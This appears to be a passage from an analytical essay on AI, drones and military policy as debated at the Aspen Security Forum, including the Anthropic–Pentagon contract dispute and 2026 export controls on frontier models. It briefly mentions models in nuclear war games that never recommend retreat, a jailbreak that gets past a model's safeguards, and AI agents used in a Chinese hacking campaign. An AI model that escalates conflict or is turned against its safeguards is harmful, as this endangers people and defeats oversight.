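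Payne's games began as crises between nuclear powers, the menu offered nuclear options, and no human teams played the same scenarios for comparison, so the figure does not measure the chance that AI would start a nuclear war. An officer might well ask a model for advice in a crisis, and a habit of never recommending retreat would matter there, even though no army proposes to let a chatbot govern a country. Mulligan's counterexample was a single game, and she did not say whether people or models made the decisions in it. About one in twenty of Payne's games also stayed free of nuclear use.

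### A general and a Google executive

The next morning David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director who is now a partner at the investment firm KKR, described the kind of war Mulligan wanted to approach slowly. The discussion is in the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025). Ukraine's commander had told Petraeus that Ukrainian forces used almost 7,000 drones in one day. People still steered most of them remotely, sometimes through fibre-optic cables because jamming blocks radio links, but Petraeus expected algorithms to take over. Humans would move from in the loop to on the loop, setting the criteria in advance, and later "may or may not even be on the loop all that much". He offered this as a forecast and did not say who would be responsible for the machines' mistakes.

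Kent Walker of Google was on the same panel. The moderator, Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, asked him how the company balanced profit against the risk of catastrophic misuse, a question Google's own chatbot had helped her write. Walker described built-in safeguards and staff who attack the models to find weaknesses. As an example of restraint, he cited a system that could recognise speech at a distance. Google saw that it could be used for surveillance and published only the close-range part, which would help people with hearing problems. Five months before the panel, Google had dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

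Walker thought the United States and China were "neck and neck", with America months ahead overall and perhaps behind in some areas. Anja Manuel expected Chinese language models to reach parity that year. She also warned of a "9/11 of AI", in which someone uses it to cause mass harm, and a "Chernobyl of AI", in which the technology itself causes the damage. She wanted governments to test models before release to prevent both, and said Chinese scientists shared the worry.

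### The Pentagon contract and the export order

The partnership that Chhabra and Mulligan had praised broke down for Anthropic within eight months. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier company permitted to run its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon accepted a ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026 it asked to renegotiate so that it could use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

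On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before put on an American firm, and military contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in Pentagon work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks and said it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case continued, citing the government's need to secure AI "during an active military conflict". In mid-2026 Anthropic was still shut out of new Pentagon contracts, though it continued to serve other agencies.

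Fried thinks the dispute is about authority. She argues that phrases such as "human in the loop" have no settled meaning, and that a supplier that interprets them for itself could cut off the military during a crisis. If each company set different limits, an operation might comply with one company's limits and violate another's. Anthropic answers that a developer remains responsible for how customers use its systems. Fried's concern about a sudden cut-off is reasonable, but it is less convincing as an argument against limits that the Pentagon had read and signed, since the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Nobody on the 2025 panel discussed what would happen if a company and the Pentagon disagreed about a use.

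Mulligan's advice about where to begin also became outdated. Alhurra reported that by the summer of 2026 the US military was expanding its use of AI to pinpoint targets for airstrikes in Iran, and that members of Congress were asking for guardrails.

Anthropic's next clash was with the Commerce Department. The company released two models, Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic could not sort customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) called this the first time the government had put export controls on a frontier model rather than on the chips it runs on. Jacob Helberg, under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the South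 China Morning Post that the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026). Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the flaw was limited and that rival models had similar ones. It fixed the problem, and the government had lifted the controls by July 1.

The order was a setback in the second of Chhabra's three races, the one for users abroad. Days later, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). A French government advisory council called the suspension a "kill switch" made real. Mulligan came closer to getting the early look at new models she wanted, though in a rougher form than she had described. Anthropic reportedly agreed to show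 the government future models before release, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

### Chips and China at the 2026 Forum

Two weeks after the controls ended, Chhabra returned to Aspen to ask for tighter controls on China. He had led export-control policy in the Biden White House, so he was defending his earlier work as well as his employer's interests. On July 15 he said the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in frontier models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He thought the lead could have been a year to 18 months without "adversarial" distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. He said Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week" that helped Chinese laboratories do this.

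That number is far higher than the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. Either the practice had grown enormously or the two counts measured different things. The 18-month lead is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, from a company that would benefit if its competitors lost access. OpenAI's Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon official, made a milder case that summer on a podcast with Chhabra, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. She put the lead at around six months and said China's researchers would have very capable models even without distillation.

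On the podcast Chhabra explained why chips still matter if rivals can copy: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent vice-president who called the shortage of chips and computing power the company's "most severe problem". Washington had meanwhile loosened its rules, and in December 2025 it approved sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. Supporters of such sales usually argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing will subsidise its own chip industry whatever Washington does. China had not yet approved H200 imports when that paper appeared.

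Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, spoke on the same day as Chhabra. According to the Aspen Security Forum's recap of the second day, *2026 ASF* (2026), he discussed export controls among other subjects, but the remark it quotes is about the wider economy. Greer said that America has lost its edge in manufacturing and must regain it, while in services "we have an edge. We need to maintain it."

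A day later, Talal Al Kaissi of the Abu Dhabi company G42, who also heads its subsidiary Core42, argued against relying on export controls. He said a race takes offence as well as defence, and "if you're only playing defense and export controls, you're not going to win" (quoted in the Aspen Security Forum's recap of the third day, *2026 ASF*, 2026). For him, offence meant spreading American AI abroad, with safeguards. Chhabra had also wanted more American data centres overseas in 2025, but the two disagree over how much control the United States should keep once the chips have left the country.

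On July 14 the Commerce Department had moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, a major gain for Al Kaissi's company, G42. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that G42 could now buy advanced chips without the security conditions attached to earlier licences, which had also limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres. The article found no new security commitments from the Emirates in return, and noted that Iranian missiles and drones had already hit data centres in the Gulf. In February G42 had announced its own voluntary plan to track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Helberg praised the plan to Congress. Because the plan is voluntary, however, G42 could presumably abandon it.

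## The Pentagon's 2025 withdrawal and what officials had said about AI

Until 2025, officials who buy and use military AI spoke at the Forum alongside the companies that sell it. The officials seldom revealed much, but one who described a programme on stage might have to account for it a year later, in front of the same journalist and some of the same suppliers.

### Two broad warnings

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at the forum's Washington edition in November 2021 that robotics, AI, precision munitions and other technologies were together causing a fundamental change in the character of war. He said the US military would be "on the wrong side of a conflict" if it did not change as well within 10 to 20 years (Cronk, 2021, *Milley Addresses Today's Military Challenges*). He cited as precedent the last shift on this scale, which came with the aeroplane,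 mechanised forces and radio.

The war in Ukraine has since borne out much of this. At the 2025 Forum, Jim Sciutto of CNN said that drones were causing 70 or 80 per cent of front-line casualties there. People still steered most of those drones, so the figure is stronger evidence for what Milley said about robotics than for what he said about AI.

By July 2024 Milley had retired and was predicting that a third of the US military could be robotic. "I lean toward humans in the loop," he said in Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024), but he thought people would have to face the question. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a weapon that picks its own targets once a person has launched it. The article was therefore wrong to say that US policy requires a human to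 pull the trigger.

Near the end of a July 2023 interview about Russia and China, Mary Louise Kelly of NPR asked William Burns, the CIA director, what journalists overlooked. He named Africa first and then the revolution in technology. The agency's use of emerging technologies, he said, would "make or break us as a professional intelligence service", according to the transcript of the CIA's *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023). Burns had been more specific in a lecture in England earlier that month, when he linked AI to "the most profound transformation of espionage tradecraft since the Cold War", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *'We have to do it faster and better than they do'* (2023). That September, a CIA official said the agency was building its own chatbot to help analysts search public material.

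### Doug Beck and the drones

The Pentagon's technology buyers gave more detail on July 19, 2023, when Doug Beck and Heidi Shyu, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, appeared with Chris Brose of Anduril. Beck had left Apple two months earlier to run the Defense Innovation Unit, which finds commercial technology for the armed forces. The transcript is in the Aspen Security Forum's *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge* (2023).

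Beck argued that Ukraine had proved commercial technology was useful in war, and that the remaining problem was buying enough of it. He said the Navy had up to 100 unmanned vessels "doing real work" and would now use AI and sensors to watch the seas around Latin America. The Navy was then aiming for a combined fleet of 100 in the Middle East, mostly supplied by partner countries, so his figure probably included other navies' boats.

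Shyu explained why promising equipment is often not adopted. A service that tests and likes a prototype puts it in its next budget request, but the money takes two years to arrive, and a small company may not last that long. Congress had given her $100 million to fill the gap, which she divided equally among ten companies, including one that made a sensor for finding underwater mines. She also described a marine who liked a prototype so much that he took it on deployment and would not give it back. Brose was less optimistic and called much of the recent innovation "theater", because a successful demonstration does not oblige anyone to buy a thousand units.

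The following month the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. The goal was to field several thousand by August 2025, with about $500 million in the first budget year, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Beck returned in July 2024 for a session with the same moderator, Gordon Lubold of The Wall Street Journal (Aspen Security Forum, *Start Ups to the Rescue*, 2024). Beck said his unit was "further along at this point than I ever could have dreamed" but still had a long way to go. As evidence, he described a counter-drone system that his unit and Special Operations Command had begun buying in 2020. The unit paid for the first few sites, the command then committed a billion dollars, and the Marine Corps was now adopting the system.

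He also described the plan for getting small drones for Army companies past the two-year gap. Congress had just allowed his unit to pay for a first production batch as well as prototypes, so it could start in 2024. In 2025 the Army would contribute money it already had, and in 2026 the regular budget would take over. Two months after the panel, the Army chose drones from Anduril and Performance Drone Works.

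The company heads beside him were not satisfied. Tara Murphy Dougherty of Govini said the Army was planning a ten-year, $1 billion software contract entirely on "cost-plus" terms, under which the government reimburses a supplier's costs and adds a fee. Companies like hers sell finished products at a fixed price, and she said none of them could bid. Troy Demmer of Gecko Robotics, whose robots inspect ships, said contracting rules were holding up a Navy purchase that a three-star admiral was "banging on the table" for. Beck blamed culture more than law and said contracting staff needed training. The suppliers had an interest in the changes they wanted, but they made specific criticisms in public to a serving official.

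Officials still said that August that Replicator was on track. They said more than 1,000 Switchblade 600 attack drones were "in the pipeline", according to Axios' *To best China, Pentagon must shed "the same old mindsets"* (2024). But by the 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems rather than thousands.

### Cyber defence: Joyce, Smith and Neuberger

Rob Joyce, the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, made a more testable prediction on July 20, 2023, in a session with Microsoft president Brad Smith recorded in the Aspen Security Forum's *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Susan Glasser of The New Yorker suggested that AI would "turbocharge" hackers, for instance by writing their phishing emails in fluent English. Joyce expected a "huge advantage to the defense", at least in the near term, because defenders had far more resources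 than criminals and AI was "pretty good at finding material created by artificial intelligence".

The second reason was weak. OpenAI withdrew its own tool for detecting AI-written text on the day he spoke because the tool was inaccurate. But detecting an intrusion is a different task from detecting a machine-written email, and Joyce's point about resources does not depend on either.

Joyce also said the government had asked AI companies to guard their models against theft. Two months later, the NSA opened a centre for AI security. Joyce said the agency had used AI for years but had never let it issue a report or make a decision on its own, which outsiders have no way to check.

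Smith wanted "safety brakes" on any AI that controls electricity, water or traffic, like the emergency brake in a lift. In war, he said, humans should stay in or on the loop, so that nobody wakes up to find "that machines started a war". But he made an exception for cyber defence, where an attack can end before anyone reads the alert. The year before, an AI system had detected and responded to an attack on a Ukrainian shipping company before a person saw it. The exception is sensible if the machine only blocks the attacker, but riskier if it also disables the attacker's computers, which may be in another country.

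The panel took place just after Chinese hackers read State and Commerce Department email through Microsoft's cloud. Smith stressed the attackers' growing sophistication. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, spoke on July 19, 2024, a few hours after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world. She spent most of the session on the outage, ransomware and the breakdown of deterrence in cyberspace, according to the transcript in the Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024). She said little about AI except that it could help with security.

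Kent Walker of Google hoped AI would reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Jeremy Fleming, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, agreed that defence still had the advantage but worried about the next generation of tools, which would act on their own. His worry was justified, because the Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used AI agents for most of the work.

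### The withdrawal

On July 14, 2025, the day before the Forum opened, the Pentagon told its speakers not to go. The website Just the News reported the story first. Axios reported that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, posted the site's headline about the "globalist" Forum with the comment "Correct".

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, explained the withdrawal by saying that the Forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD" and that the department would concentrate on lethality and the "warrior ethos". Press secretary Kingsley Wilson told Just the News that the Forum had invited "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home" and that it promoted "the evil of globalism" and "hatred for the President of the United States". Just the News said the Pentagon objected to former Biden officials on the programme who had criticised Trump, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon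 pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event*.

Air Force Times named nine of the missing speakers: Navy Secretary John Phelan; the heads of four military commands, Samuel Paparo (Indo-Pacific), Bryan Fenton (Special Operations), Stephen Whiting (Space) and Randall Reed (Transportation); John Brennan, deputy head of Africa Command; Jeff Kruse of the Defense Intelligence Agency; Trey Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images; and Beck.

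Their planned subjects included AI and national security, and the adoption of commercial technology for war. Beck was missing from the commercial technology session, which Sciutto opened by telling the audience that the Defense Innovation Unit's place on the panel was "one of the victims" of the decision. Kruse had been due on a panel about the evolution of warfare, but the Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025), which lists the programme after the withdrawal, has no session of that name. The panel on AI and national security went ahead with Anthropic, OpenAI and a former congressman. Whitworth would have suited that panel, but Air Force Times does not match officials to sessions.

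The commercial technology panel illustrates what was missing. In the Aspen Security Forum's *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025), Sciutto asks whether Beck's unit is succeeding, and Joe Felter of Stanford University answers in Beck's absence. "Obviously the short answer is yes," he says, adding that Beck would admit there was a way to go. Brose then praises the unit for giving Anduril its start in counter-drone work. When Sciutto asks whether the new budget law puts money in the right places, Brose thinks so but says the details are still to be determined. Beck could have been asked about all of this, and about Replicator, which had only weeks left to reach its target.

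Beck resigned that August, and Hegseth dismissed Kruse the same month. People at the Forum had hoped to ask Kruse about his agency's leaked finding that American strikes had done limited damage to Iran's nuclear programme, according to Jewish Insider's *Pentagon yanks officials from bipartisan Aspen forum* (2025).

The rest of the administration did not formally join the boycott. Adam Boehler, the envoy for hostages, stayed on the agenda. Tom Barrack, ambassador to Turkey and envoy to Syria, was still expected on the opening day, but the agenda lists the Middle East session without him. Israel bombed Damascus that Wednesday, so he may have been busy with that rather than boycotting.

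### Globalism, bias and a closed circle

The Forum replied that it had invited several members of Trump's cabinet, had welcomed officials of both parties for more than a decade, and would keep its invitations open. The record supports this. Serving Pentagon leaders had appeared since 2010, including during Trump's first term. The 2025 speakers included Mark Esper and Dan Brouillette, Trump's former defense and energy secretaries, and Balázs Orbán, political director to Hungary's nationalist prime minister. At the 2024 Forum, Dougherty had said that a second Trump administration could be good for technology companies trying to work with the Pentagon.

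Having Republicans on stage does not fully answer the charge, though. Jon Kelly, chairman of the local county Republicans, called the Aspen Institute "extreme left leaning", but his more precise complaint was that the Forum promotes "liberal internationalism", as he told The Aspen Times in *'Globalism' prompts Pentagon to withdraw senior military officials from Aspen Security Forum*. This is the view that alliances, trade and international institutions make America safer. Condoleezza Rice, Robert Gates and Stephen Hadley all served Republican presidents and broadly share it, so their presence shows a balance of parties more than of foreign policies. The Forum also looked less bipartisan in 2025. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, was due on the Senate panel, but the agenda lists only two Democrats for it.

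Even so, a bias towards alliances is a poor reason to skip sessions on AI and drones, where the Pentagon and the other speakers largely agreed. Four days before the withdrawal, Hegseth had ordered the services to buy small drones much faster. On the day of the withdrawal, the Pentagon announced its AI contracts with Anthropic and Google, and both companies sent executives to Aspen that week. Wilson alleged "hatred for the President" without giving an example. Former officials also commonly criticise the president at such conferences, whichever party is in office.

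Later in July, the Pentagon widened the policy by suspending its officials' appearances at all think-tank events while it reviewed them. But Whitworth, still the agency's director, was listed on the programme of an intelligence industry summit that September (INSA, 2025). His superiors evidently had no general objection to his being interviewed in public.

Critics with quite different politics might find the Forum too close to the Pentagon. Semafor (2023) wrote in a diary from that year's event that it is "easy to fall into groupthink" there on Ukraine, China, Russia and Iran. Anderson, who likes the Forum, called it a must for anyone in the private sector working on defence, and a place where officials could be "semi-honest" in public and "truly honest" off the record. His group had used it to give government officials material about Chinese theft of intellectual property. Such off-the-record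 access is useful for those who can afford a pass, but the better conversations may be closed to the public.

The technology panels show how narrow the range of speakers can be. In 2023 Beck cited the audience and the names "up on the board" as evidence that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon now trusted each other. Nobody on his two panels, or on the one he missed, came from an organisation that opposes autonomous weapons or military spending. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that "investing in AI" should not become a blank cheque for the Pentagon and wanted clear rules on responsibility for military AI. At the Forum, objections of this kind have tended to come from the audience, as in 2025, when Emma Belcher asked about nuclear war games.

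### The officials who came back

The 2026 agenda listed no serving Pentagon official or head of a US intelligence agency. The closest to one was Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative, who now chairs the Defense Policy Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. He was there to talk about trade. The agenda does not show who declined an invitation, so the absence could have been the Pentagon's decision, the Forum's or both.

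The organisers did find more speakers sympathetic to the administration or its ideas. They included Lighthizer, a leading advocate of tariffs, Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, and Chris Ruddy, who runs the conservative network Newsmax. This time the senators included two Republicans, Cornyn and Bill Cassidy. On the other side, two former Obama aides recorded their podcast there.

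Three of the men the Pentagon had pulled in 2025, all now out of office, also came. Phelan gave a 20-minute interview. Fenton joined a discussion of American ideals that touched on the military's role. Whitworth moderated a lunchtime talk on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven.

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. People label objects such as vehicles and buildings in thousands of images, and a computer-vision model learns from the labels to mark similar objects in new footage. Analysts can then check the results. Google worked on the project at first, but after thousands of its employees protested, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Maven has since grown into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Whitworth's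 agency took over much of the image analysis in 2023, so he could have explained how often the software is wrong and what analysts do about it, but at the 2026 Forum he was there to interview Manson.

Other officials returned after moving to the private sector. Joyce came back in 2025 as the founder of Joyce Cyber, a consultancy. Timothy Haugh, whom Trump dismissed in April 2025 as head of both Cyber Command and the NSA, founded a firm called The Haugh Way. He sat on two panels in 2026, one on the spread of AI with Talal Al Kaissi of G42 and one on technology and industry with Cassidy and Cornyn. Chhabra had also moved, from the White House to Anthropic.

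Neuberger is now a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z, whose investments include Anduril. On July 16, 2026, she joined a 45-minute panel on AI, safety and national security that Kelly moderated. The Aspen Security Forum's *What's Next* (2026) lists the other panelists as David van Weel, the Dutch justice minister; Robin Colwell of Intel; and Amber Miller of the Hewlett Foundation. They discussed AI-enabled cyber attacks, quantum technology and codebreaking, according to the Aspen Security Forum's recap.

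Van Weel, the only serving official on the panel, complained that the Netherlands was behind in using AI. He blamed this partly on politicians "scaring people" and "regulating it too soon". The complaint about regulation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the European Union's main rules for high-risk AI had not yet taken effect, though companies may have held back in anticipation. No American official was there to give the US government's view, a month after it had forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

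Former officials can be franker than serving ones, as Milley was about robots once he had retired, and they know how the government works. Serving officials often hold back. Burns would not say whether Chinese intelligence was behind the 2023 email hack, and Joyce would say only that the NSA employed tens of thousands of people. But now that they have left government, Neuberger cannot commit it to anything and Haugh cannot say what Cyber Command will do next. Neuberger's firm also profits if the Pentagon buys from companies the firm has invested in.

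Congress can still summon the people who run these programmes, and officials still speak at industry events. The Forum offered a less common setting, where a reporter could question a Pentagon official who buys military AI alongside the companies that sell it. In 2024 this led to a public argument over a specific Army contract. In 2025, after the Pentagon withdrew, the companies described its progress in its absence.
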